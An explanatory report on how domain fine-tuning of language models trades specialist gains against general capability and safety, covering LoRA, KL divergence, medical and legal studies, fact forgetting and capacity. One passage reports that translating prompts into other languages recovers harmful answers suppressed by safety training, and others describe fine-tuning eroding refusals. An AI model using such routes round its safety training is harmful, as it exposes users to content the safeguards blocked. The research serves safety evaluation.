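# Domain specialisation, general capability and safety in fine-tuned language models: what theory says about the trade-off

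## What does a model gain and risk when it is fine-tuned for a domain?

Domain fine-tuning is the further training of a general-purpose language model on material from one field, such as medicine, law, finance or software engineering, to improve its work in that field. Because this training adjusts the same parameters the model uses for everything else, it can also change how the model behaves on unrelated tasks. For example, a model that a hospital fine-tunes on clinical questions may answer them better but make more mistakes in ordinary arithmetic, or comply with a dangerous request it would previously have declined. This can happen even if the training data contains nothing harmful.

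The side effects of fine-tuning matter even to a buyer who cares only about one domain. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* that answering a medical question still takes ordinary reading comprehension, and that a financial assistant still has to follow instructions nobody anticipated.

### From raw text to a starting model

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, developers run the model over a huge body of text, mostly from the web, and keep adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens which really did come next become more probable. The quantity they push down is the loss. For one token it is the negative natural logarithm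 of the probability that the model gave to that token, and for a whole text it is the sum:

loss = − Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss on each token is measured in nats. It is 0.11 for a token to which the model gave probability 0.9, 0.69 for one at 0.5, and 4.6 for one at 0.01. Training on a token the model already expected therefore barely changes the parameters, while training on a surprising one changes them much more.

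A model that has only been pre-trained continues documents rather than answering questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pre-trained version named George W. Bush and then went on to produce text about Florida politics and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a further-trained version of the same model, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped. Pre-trained models also have more serious problems. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists stereotyped output, heavy fabrication, leaks of private information and ready help with illegal activities.

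Developers deal with both problems in post-training. They usually start with instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in which the model trains on fixed example answers. The loss is the same as before, but it normally counts only the answer's tokens. Developers then use preference training, which relies on judgements about which of two answers is better, and often reinforcement learning (RL) on problems whose answers a program can check. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 used about a million instruction examples, about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 checkable prompts. Safety training is part of these same stages. Developers include refusals among the example answers and reward harmless replies in the preference data. What the model learns from this is stored in the same parameters as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry.

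The product is the starting model, the thing a hospital or a law firm actually picks up.

### Ways of specialising it

Continued pre-training takes the most compute. The model keeps learning to predict text, now mostly text from the domain. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) puts this specialising phase at about 20% of total training time in many projects. SFT on domain questions and answers takes less compute and is much more common among small developers. In RL, the model writes its own answers, a checker or a scoring model rates them, and the update makes the highly rated ones more likely. Researchers call this on-policy training because the text comes from the current model instead of a fixed dataset.

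Serious projects combine continued pre-training, SFT and RL. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model built on Kimi K2.5, a general model with 1.04 trillion parameters from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, continued pre-training on data that was mostly code, added a short SFT phase on coding tasks, and then ran large-scale RL in environments that imitate real sessions with its product. The company reports scores comparable to the leading systems of the time at a lower serving cost, and credits the saving to specialising entirely on code. *MDAgent2* (2026) used the same three stages on a much smaller scale to specialise an 8-billion-parameter model in molecular dynamics (the simulation of moving atoms), but mixed general data into the first two to keep the model's ordinary language skills. Mixing in earlier training data,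 or data like it, is called replay.

A separate choice is how much of the model to leave open to change. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed something cheaper. A model's parameters sit mostly in large matrices, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each chosen matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains two smaller matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W, in practice after being multiplied by a scaling constant. A W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, A has the reverse, and together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the number in W. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained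 parameters by a factor of 10,000.

A LoRA-tuned model can move far from where it began, because a low rank limits the number of independent directions in which a matrix can move but not how far it goes. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning across many settings. It found that LoRA learns as well on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, but falls behind when the dataset is too large for the added matrices to hold. So the choice of LoRA over full fine-tuning is not enough to predict how much a model will forget.

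### How far has a model moved?

Test scores show whether a model got worse at something that somebody thought to test. To measure how far its behaviour moved, good or bad, researchers compare the probabilities before and after with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

This is the average log ratio of an outcome's probability under P to its probability under Q, with outcomes drawn from P. It is zero only when P and Q are identical.

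Suppose a user asks about mixing two medicines, and a reply can begin in only two ways: with a caution, or straight away with a dose. The starting model opens with the caution 90% of the time. After training on terse clinical answers, the tuned model does so 50% of the time. With the starting model as P,

KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats.

With the tuned model as P, the same formula gives 0.51 nats. The gap between the two orders widens as the change becomes more extreme. If the tuned model opened with the caution only once in a thousand replies, the divergence would be 5.9 nats with the starting model as P and 2.3 with the tuned model as P. The first order weights outcomes by how often the starting model produces them, so it gives a large value when a common behaviour nearly disappears. The second weights them by how often the tuned model produces them, so the now-rare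 caution contributes little to the average. Any claim about "the KL" between two models therefore needs to specify the order, especially when the divergence is a training objective.

Developers also use KL divergence to limit how far a model changes during training. In RL, they commonly subtract β × KL from the reward, where KL is the divergence from the current model to the model at the start of the run. According to Lambert, a large β keeps the model close to its starting point, while a small β lets it change more to increase reward.

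KL is also limited because it measures how much a model's outputs change, but not whether the change is good or bad. In the example above, KL is 0.37 nats whether the lost cautions were saving lives or were an unnecessary annoyance to pharmacists.

### Three things at stake

Domain capability is performance on tasks from the field that were held out of the training data. General capability is performance on tasks outside the field that the model could already do before fine-tuning. Safety behaviour is the refusals, cautions and honest conduct that earlier safety training instilled. A measured fall in general capability or safety behaviour counts as forgetting, whether fine-tuning erased it or only made it harder to bring out.

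Domain capability is the easiest to define. For finance, Li and colleagues used FinQA, in which the model reads part of a company report and writes out a short calculation. Software runs the calculation, and the answer counts only if the result is right. General capability is much vaguer, and they measured it as the mean score on three multiple-choice tests, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), HellaSwag (picking the sensible continuation of a short passage) and ARC-C (school science). A model could keep the same mean score and still lose the ability to write a decent letter or decline a request for help with a fraud. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a held-out suite provides evidence about the behaviours it tests but no guarantee about others.

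Safety is even harder to assess. Anwar and colleagues criticise the common practice of reducing it to harmlessness, meaning that raters find no harmful response, and note that the right balance depends on the setting. Refusing to discuss lethal doses is sensible with an anonymous member of the public but unhelpful to a hospital pharmacist. A drop in refusals after medical training therefore does not necessarily make the model less safe. An evaluator has to count harmful requests that the model now answers separately from legitimate ones that it used to refuse.

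The term "alignment tax" can cause confusion in this literature. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the general score before safety training minus the general score after it, so it measures the general capability lost when safety is added. In domain fine-tuning, the model already has the safety behaviour, and the worry is that later training for something else will erode it. Anwar and colleagues avoid the word "tax", partly because it suggests that anyone who accepts the loss will get an aligned model.

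### The trade-off frontier

Imagine that a developer trains three versions of a model and scores each out of 100.

| Invented model | Domain test | General test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 |
| B | 72 | 60 |
| C | 70 | 55 |

B beats C on both tests, so nobody who cares only about these two scores has a reason to choose C. Choosing between A and B means trading eight domain points against ten general ones, and the developer has to judge which matter more. A and B form the trade-off frontier, the set of trained models for which no other model is better on one measure without being worse on another. Economists call this the Pareto frontier and say that B dominates C.

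Adding a measure can change which models are on the frontier. If C were the safest of the three models, it would be back on the frontier, because neither of the others would match it on every measure. A chart with two axes can therefore make a model look simply worse than its rivals when it is better on a measure the chart leaves out.

A frontier of this kind also covers only the models that somebody has trained. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) drew a frontier for each of two training runs, one with SFT and one with a preference method, by saving six checkpoints per run and joining the points that no other checkpoint from the same run dominated. A different learning rate might have put a point above either line, so a measured frontier is only a lower bound on what is achievable.

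### Losses that better methods avoid

Some of the general capability that models lose in fine-tuning is due to a bad method, although people often talk about "the trade-off" as though every loss were necessary for the gain. In the finance experiment of Li and colleagues, a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, began with 34.2 on the finance test and 57.8 on the general suite. Learning from an external teacher model raised its finance score to 55.5 but lowered its general score to 53.0. Li and colleagues' own method, in which a copy of the model first becomes a specialist and then gives feedback on a second copy's answers, reached 59.5 and 55.2 with the same financial examples. At least 2.2 of the 4.8 general points lost with the external teacher were therefore avoidable.

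It is less clear whether plain SFT could have avoided any of its general loss. It had by far the largest drop on the general suite, to 50.4, but also the best finance score, 61.5, so the comparison does not prove that any of the loss was avoidable at that level of finance skill. Its two-point lead in finance is small for a test of 1,147 questions, where chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.4 points, but the same ordering appeared on larger tests in medicine and law.

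Avoiding the loss also takes extra computation or labour. The better method took 1.7 times the computing time of plain SFT. Replay is the obvious remedy, but it requires collecting and filtering good general data and then tuning the mixture, as *Recovering General Capabilities via Uncertainty-Calibrated Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes.

Some losses are unavoidable because the old and new standards contradict each other. Suppose the old standard requires the model to open its reply to a certain prompt with a caution at least 80% of the time, and the new domain standard requires it to open its reply to the same prompt with a bare figure at least 70% of the time. No training method, amount of data or model size can satisfy both, because the probabilities would add up to at least 150%. But if the prompt states when the user is a clinician, the model can treat the two cases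 differently. The loss is therefore unavoidable only if the prompt is held fixed. Other losses also depend on fixed conditions. A model of a given size can store only so much, and a developer without access to the original training data cannot know everything that needs protecting.

In 2024, it was still an open question whether the losses seen in practice are mostly of the first kind or the second. That year, Anwar and colleagues published an agenda of 18 foundational challenges, one of which is titled "Safety-Performance Trade-offs Are Poorly Understood". This challenge covers more than domain fine-tuning, but it includes the same question of what causes the trade-offs and whether they are fundamental or can be overcome with better methods. The agenda describes the evidence as mixed. It cites Constitutional AI, which trains a model on feedback from an AI applying written principles, and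 which improved on standard preference training in both performance and safety. It also cites work arguing that safety will reduce performance considerably whatever the method.

These two kinds of evidence conflict less than they seem to. An improvement on both counts shows that the older method was below the frontier, but leaves open whether methods at the frontier must trade one for the other. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey from June 2026, is similarly cautious about the alignment tax and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

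### What a theory would have to deliver

The first thing a developer needs before paying for a training run is a prediction of how far the general and safety scores will fall, given the starting model, dataset and settings. The prediction has to be accurate enough to choose between two plans. Researchers can already do something close to this for gains in domain performance. Cursor gave a smaller model three different amounts of continued pre-training on code, put each version through the same SFT and RL, and found that the loss after SFT predicted the reward that RL would reach. A quantity that researchers can compute only from the finished model may explain forgetting very well, but a developer can't use it to choose a plan before training.

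A prediction estimates the likely loss from fine-tuning. For safety, the developer will also want a bound, which is a limit that the loss cannot exceed if certain conditions hold. A bound is worthless if it is too loose, such as a guarantee that a score out of 100 will fall by no more than 100, or if it depends on a constant that nobody knows how to measure in a real model.

Finally, a theory should identify what to change, such as using fewer training steps, a lower learning rate, some replay data, or RL instead of SFT. It should also predict how large the change needs to be and how much domain capability will be lost, because nearly everything that slows forgetting can also slow learning.

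## How large are the gains and the losses?

Whether specialisation is worth the losses it causes elsewhere depends on how much a model gains in its own domain, and that gain is often smaller than people expect. The best evidence comes from medicine, where research groups keep releasing medical versions of open general models that anyone can test against the originals.

### Medical models and the general models behind them

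In 2024 the usual way to build a medical model was to continue pre-training an open model such as Llama 2 on biomedical articles. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) compared ten medical models with the general models they started from, so that each pair differed only in medical training. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, since a prompt that suits one model can handicap another, and counted a win only when the difference was statistically significant. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 26.7% of the comparisons, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%. In an earlier version, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), which covered seven medical models and no clinical notes, the medical models won 12.1%,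 tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%.

Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned both members of each pair on the training questions for each test, which is closer to what a hospital would do. The medical models were then more accurate on questions of medical knowledge, but only by 1.6% on average, and they still showed no significant gain on clinical notes. Most of them had trained on journal articles, which are written differently from clinical notes such as discharge summaries.

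Earlier papers had reported clearer gains partly because they made looser comparisons. Of the nine families of medical model in the study, three were released without any published comparison with the general model they were built on, and none was released with a test of statistical significance.

Those models descend from Llama 2, early Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, and newer medical models do better. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and found that recent medical models improved on their general counterparts in almost every case. One of them, the 32-billion-parameter Baichuan-M2, beat much larger general models. But the advantage depends on the kind of task. On open-ended tasks, the 235-billion-parameter Baichuan-M3 had a win rate of 0.568, against 0.516 for Qwen3 235B Thinking, a general model of the same size. On questions with a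 checkable answer, the two were nearly equal, at 0.598 and 0.603.

While building their grader, Warner and colleagues also noticed that medically tuned models, like small models in general, were more likely to ignore instructions about answer format and would give the right answer in the wrong form. They therefore wrote a lenient grader that accepts a letter, the text of the answer or both, because a strict one would have counted failures to follow instructions as gaps in medical knowledge.

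Several groups have compared Google's Gemma 3 with its medical version, MedGemma, and their results help to explain when specialising is useful. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) found that at 4 billion parameters MedGemma was better at diagnosis in most specialties, with its largest lead in nephrology. At 27 billion parameters it had no advantage in nephrology, neurology or radiology. *MedMeta* (2026) tested how well models could write the conclusions of medical meta-analyses. MedGemma did significantly better than Gemma when both relied on knowledge stored during training, but the difference was not significant when the researchers supplied source documents. Medical training had mostly improved the model's recall, which is less useful to a hospital with a good search system.

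A developer also has to consider whether the next general model will outperform a specialised one. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) measured relative gains of about 17% for the small MedGemma and 20% for BioMed-R1-8B over the models they came from. But Qwen3-8B, which had no medical tuning, had the highest average in the comparison.

Specialising a model sometimes makes it worse in its own domain. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared UltraMedical, a medical fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B, with the general model on two tests of understanding medical jargon. UltraMedical did worse on both and was more overconfident about specialist terms. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), a study of clinical models, cites earlier evidence that additional pre-training can make a model worse at predicting text from the domain it was trained on.

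The gains seem to be largest where the general model had little relevant training. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) continued the training of three general models on German medical text. Adaptation raised the Qwen2.5-based models' win rate against the much larger Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct about 3.5-fold. To achieve this, the researchers had to restore the models' ability to follow instructions by merging, which combines the weights of two models. The merged models gave wordier answers and sometimes mixed languages.

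### Facts the model did not know

Domain data usually contains facts that are new to the starting model, and fine-tuning is often meant to teach them. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) examined how learning new facts affects the facts a model already has. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 that had only been pre-trained, and short questions with a single answer, such as where a place is. They asked each question after ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set they recorded the model's top answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if the right answer never appeared. Then they fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts.

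The model picked up unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on separate test questions usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data. By then it had fitted most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, which had done almost no harm. The harm came later, as the model finally memorised them. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern in a linear fit,

test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

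where K is the number of known examples the model has fitted, divided by the size of the whole dataset, and U is the same for unknown examples. Take a dataset that is half known and half unknown. A model that has fitted all the known half and nothing else should score about 40.6%, and one that has fitted everything about 36.4%. The fit accounts for 86% of the variation, but it describes one model and one sort of question, so the coefficients are no use for predicting the loss in a legal model.

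The loss depends heavily on the mixture of known and unknown facts in the training data. After 50 passes over only unknown facts, the model correctly answered 55.8% of the questions it had reliably answered before, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early. With a natural mixture, the figure was 95.5% after 50 passes and 98.0% with early stopping.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on newer open models, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then dropped by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not drop when they left the unknown facts out, so the loss came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

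Kaplan and colleagues taught models about invented places and found that the kind of new fact affected forgetting more than the number of facts. After learning that "Bergadena" is in Greece, a model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random identifiers instead of names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million of them. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that models become more likely to produce newly learned answers in unrelated contexts.

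Ordinary instruction data does less harm than these laboratory datasets, which consist entirely of isolated facts. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same small Qwen model on 15,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. Its accuracy on held-out facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%, a small loss of 2.5 points. The loss is about three times as large if we compare the final accuracy with what the model could have achieved, taken as 86.9%, the best value at any point in their runs.

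When a developer mainly wants to add facts, all this favours supplying them as documents with each question, as in the MedGemma comparison, and keeping fine-tuning for skills and style.

### Losses by type of training and by ability

Fine-tuning can worsen many things besides factual recall. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) combines 28 existing benchmarks to measure as many of them as possible. It groups them into what a model can do when prompted well (knowledge, reasoning, other languages), what it does by default (whether it refuses, how much it writes), and how reliably it follows instructions about format, tools and earlier turns of a conversation. The study tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, before and after training on legal or medical data. It reports each change as a percentage of the starting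 model's score, so a drop from 50 to 45 counts as 10%.

The models trained for a single pass using SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO), or both in turn. SFT used 60,000 examples, half from the domain and half general. DPO, a form of preference training, used 126,000 pairs of answers, 40% of them from the domain. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and measures both against a frozen copy of the starting model, which discourages large departures from that model.

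SFT did far more damage. In a comparison with matched data and settings, the average loss was 12.7% after SFT and 2.7% after DPO. A smaller trial of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on legal data came out at roughly 4%. The averages for SFT on legal data vary a great deal with the ability and the model family:

| Change after SFT on legal data | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | −4.3% | −11.3% | little change |
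| Completeness of answers | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

Qwen lost ability in other languages, although it looks safe in this table. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's multilingual score fell by 16.4%, while its scores rose slightly on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and on a common test of instruction-following. A developer who ran only those two tests would have concluded that nothing was lost. Llama models lost up to 29.4% on multilingual tasks after SFT, while Gemma models lost hardly anything. Model size did not predict the losses, except in citing sources correctly, where smaller models lost more.

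Some of these changes are not clearly losses. Many lawyers would prefer shorter answers without emojis. One of the largest figures in the study, a 54.9% fall for Gemma, comes from a test of how often the model attempts a response after the researchers have cut the question off the end of a long prompt. A refusal lowers the model's score, even though there was no question to answer. Thede and colleagues accept that such changes may be good or bad depending on the use. Their 12.7% average therefore combines lost skills with changes in how the model responds, so it doesn't mean that a model is 12.7% less capable.

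SFT changed scores on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, by between −0.7% and +9.6% depending on the model, with a mean of about 2.3%. DPO averaged about 4.3%, so on that measure it gained more and lost less. The medical results were mixed. SFT improved all seven models at classifying causal claims in biomedical abstracts, while DPO made two of them worse. When a language model judged medical advice from the tuned models against advice from the starting models, it chose the DPO versions 69% to 89% of the time and the SFT versions at most 42% of the time, but DPO had trained on preferences of that kind. Which method is on the trade-off frontier therefore depends on the domain task.

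### Is the domain to blame?

To test whether narrow training data causes forgetting, Thede and colleagues replaced their legal data with the same amount of general data from Tülu 3 and retrained the mid-sized models under the same settings. The general data had no consistent advantage. Models trained on it kept the completeness of their answers better than those trained on the legal data, but lost more of their ability to do mathematics, reason and refuse unsafe requests. Removing the general data that made up half of the legal mixture also gave mixed results, and for some abilities the models forgot less without it.

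The starting models had already been through their makers' own post-training, on data that outsiders don't have. A public instruction dataset is as new to such a model as a legal one, and can overwrite the maker's tuning just as well. The experiments on new facts suggest that some datasets do more harm than others, but a developer cannot estimate the loss from the domain alone.

*IndustryLLM* (2026) reports more encouraging results, though there are some gaps in the evidence. It describes an Alibaba model for industrial procurement, which has to recognise, for example, that a buyer who types "16674" means a Chinese standard for flanged bolts. Alibaba took a pre-trained Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, continued its pre-training on a pool of about 100 billion tokens, including 60 billion of general text for replay, and finished with SFT. On a test of industrial knowledge marked out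 of 3, the score rose from 1.64 to 1.80 after continued pre-training and to 2.12 after SFT. Alibaba's general-purpose version of the same pre-trained model scored 1.90. The developers had used errors on this test to decide what data to make, so the test somewhat favours their model. On a separate task, turning buyers' messages into structured queries, continued pre-training raised exact matches from 11.9% to 14.8% when both versions then had the same SFT.

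*IndustryLLM* has high general scores, with 89.0 on MMLU and 96.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It is unclear whether specialisation lowered them, because Alibaba did not test the model before and after under the same procedure. The closest comparison is with the general-purpose version, which scores higher on nine of the eleven benchmarks they share. The gap is 5.9 points on graduate-level science questions and at most 3.3 points on the other eight. The two sets of scores come from different test set-ups, and the models had different SFT, so the gaps may have little to do with specialising in procurement. The results are consistent with either a small general loss or none.

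A smaller experiment from the same project tests the trade-off more directly. The team trained three copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10 billion industrial and 15 billion general tokens, varying only how the industrial text was written. Training on the raw documents raised the industrial score by 2.5 points. Rewriting them all in one genre and style raised it by 5.1, but that model scored about one point lower on MMLU-Pro than the one trained on raw text. Using many genres and styles raised the industrial score by 6.7, and that model's MMLU-Pro score was slightly higher than the other two. A one-point difference between single runs is weak evidence, but in this experiment the model that gained the most in its domain did not lose the most general capability.

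### Reading a safety score

Measuring safety requires a person or a program to judge free text, and fine-tuning can change the text in ways that mislead the judge. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) show how badly the judge can be misled. They used LoRA to fine-tune four small chat models on harmless data with checkable answers: school mathematics, science questions with written reasoning, multiple-choice science questions, and yes/no questions about a passage. None of these is a professional domain, but a developer specialising a model would face the same measurement problems. They then gave each model 1,840 harmful prompts and had Llama Guard, a classifier made by Meta, flag harmful responses. The table gives the percentage flagged for the version of each model that was most accurate on its new task.

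| Training data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| School mathematics | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| Yes/no questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

The two alarming numbers are the 48.7 and 35.8 for Qwen after multiple-choice training. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the responses, they found that the models answered even harmful questions with a single letter, as they had been trained to do. Llama Guard flagged many of those letters as unsafe, although they contained no harmful information. The models had lost the ability to hold a conversation, a serious loss of general capability that the classifier recorded as a loss of safety. The researchers recommend always measuring perplexity alongside safety.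 Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to another language model, and it was high for these responses.

The same fault could make a model look safer than it is. Qwen 4B went from 27.0% to 5.2% after training on yes/no questions, and a model that answers every request with "True" or "False" may be scored as safe.

The mathematics and science results are easier to trust, because those models still wrote whole sentences. The Llama 8B model's accuracy rose from 45.9% to 68.5% in mathematics and from 48.1% to 74.1% in science. Its rate of harmful responses rose by 1.8 percentage points in the mathematics case and fell by 1.5 in the science case. With 1,840 prompts, each rate has a standard error of about half a point, so both changes are small but real.

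Whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less safe can depend on the test. After mathematics training, Llama 8B looked safer than its starting model on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. Safety also generally got worse in the first pass or two through the data and then recovered. A classifier that looked for compliance counted more failures than Llama Guard did, because a model can respond to a harmful request with something harmless. A single figure for "safety lost in fine-tuning" therefore means little without the prompts, the judge, the stage of training and some check that the model still writes sensibly. Harmless data can weaken refusals under DPO as well as SFT. In the legal models of Thede and colleagues, DPO reduced refusals of unsafe requests by 1.1% in the Qwen family and 7.1% in the Llama family, although it did less damage than SFT on most other measures.

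### Erased, or only out of reach?

A model can fail a test even though its parameters still hold the ability being tested. A different prompt or a little retraining may then bring the ability back, whereas the model would have to relearn an erased ability from scratch.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, tested this with prompts. They hypothesised that a model implicitly infers which task a prompt sets, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. If so, a model should do better on a prompt that requires the same ability but looks unlike the fine-tuning data. Most fine-tuning data is in English, so they translated the prompts into other languages. This recovered some of the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which instruction tuning had weakened, and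 some of the reasoning that a model had lost in training on code. It also recovered harmful answers that safety training had suppressed, so safety training, too, can leave an ability in place and only make it harder to reach.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about one group of invented people and then about a second group. The model's accuracy on the first group collapsed very early in the second round. They then retrained it briefly on some members of the first group and tested it on the others, and its accuracy on those others recovered too. The retraining data did not contain the facts about them, so the model must have kept those facts and lost only the ability to produce them when asked.

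Other results are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. When Thede and colleagues ran DPO after SFT, the Llama models' loss in instruction-following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and a 14.1% loss in the completeness of their answers became a 4.8% gain. Most of the preference data was general, though, so the models may have relearned part of what they had lost. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* traced the jargon problem in the medical model UltraMedical to excessive weight on certain components that respond to jargon, and found no sign that fine-tuning had reorganised the underlying knowledge.

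The 15-point loss of facts in the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues is harder to explain as a failure to retrieve facts the model still stores. Training on known facts alone teaches the same style of answer, yet it caused no loss. Training on random identifiers with unfamiliar answers caused almost none. The loss appeared when the new names resembled old ones, and the model's internal representations of the old names shifted at the same time. That looks more like interference with the stored facts, though a shifted representation does not prove that they were erased.

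The same doubt applies to gains. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, fine-tuning raised Llama 1B's score from 19.3% to 68.6% on science questions that mostly have four options, and from 42.1% to 87.3% on yes/no questions. Both starting scores are worse than guessing, so many of the model's original answers must have been in a form the grader could not read. Some of the improvement therefore came from learning to answer in the expected format.

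Recovery experiments can show that an ability survived fine-tuning, but they cannot prove that it was lost. If the ability returns with a new prompt, or after retraining that could not have taught it, the model had it all along. If it does not return, another prompt might still have worked. Nearly all the figures for forgetting come from ordinary before-and-after scores, which cannot distinguish a lost ability from one the model still has but does not show.

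## Do models forget because they run out of capacity?

A language model has a fixed number of parameters, and each can hold only so much information. If the model is already full before fine-tuning, it can learn medicine or law only by losing something else, whatever the training method. If it has room to spare, any loss must come from how developers train it.

### How much a parameter can hold

Researchers measure capacity in bits. One bit distinguishes between two equally likely options, so a birth date picked at random from 67,200 possible dates carries log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote biographies of invented people, choosing each person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer at random. These details carry about 48 bits per person, not counting the name. They trained models from scratch on up to 20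 million such people and calculated from the models' accuracy how many bits the models must have stored. Across many sizes and shapes of network, it was about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could store the details of roughly 40 million of these people.

A model needs a lot of training to store that much. Models stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, the useful knowledge stored at 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of the useful passages reduced that factor to two.

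In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings instead of language. Each string had 64 tokens, each picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carried 11 bits and a string carried 704. No string helped to predict another. If a trained model assigns a string a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, it needs 200 bits to encode it, so it must have memorised the other 504. They enlarged the dataset until the total amount memorised stopped rising, which happened at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

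The two figures measure different things, since Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model can give in answer to a question, and Morris and colleagues counted anything that makes the training strings easier to predict. In megabytes they come to:

| Parameters | At 2 bits each | At 3.6 bits each | Size of the 16-bit file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 1.5 MB | 2.7 MB | 12 MB |
| 1 billion | 250 MB | 450 MB | 2 GB |

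Capacity limits seem to matter in full-sized models too, at least for obscure facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, which accounted for 91% of the variation. Newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size, although reasoning at a given size has improved quickly. A domain made up of thousands of rare facts is therefore more likely to strain a model's capacity than one that mostly requires a new skill or style.

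### Fine-tuning data is small by comparison

Most fine-tuning datasets are tiny compared with these capacities. The 1.5-billion-parameter model of Kaplan and colleagues lost about 15 points of accuracy on known facts while it learned 8,000 new ones. Even at a generous 50 bits each, the new facts come to 400,000 bits, and the model can hold about 3 billion at the lower estimate. If it had been full, it would have needed to clear about 0.013% of its storage, far too little to explain a 15-point loss. A shortage of capacity also wouldn't explain why a million facts about random identifiers did almost no harm.

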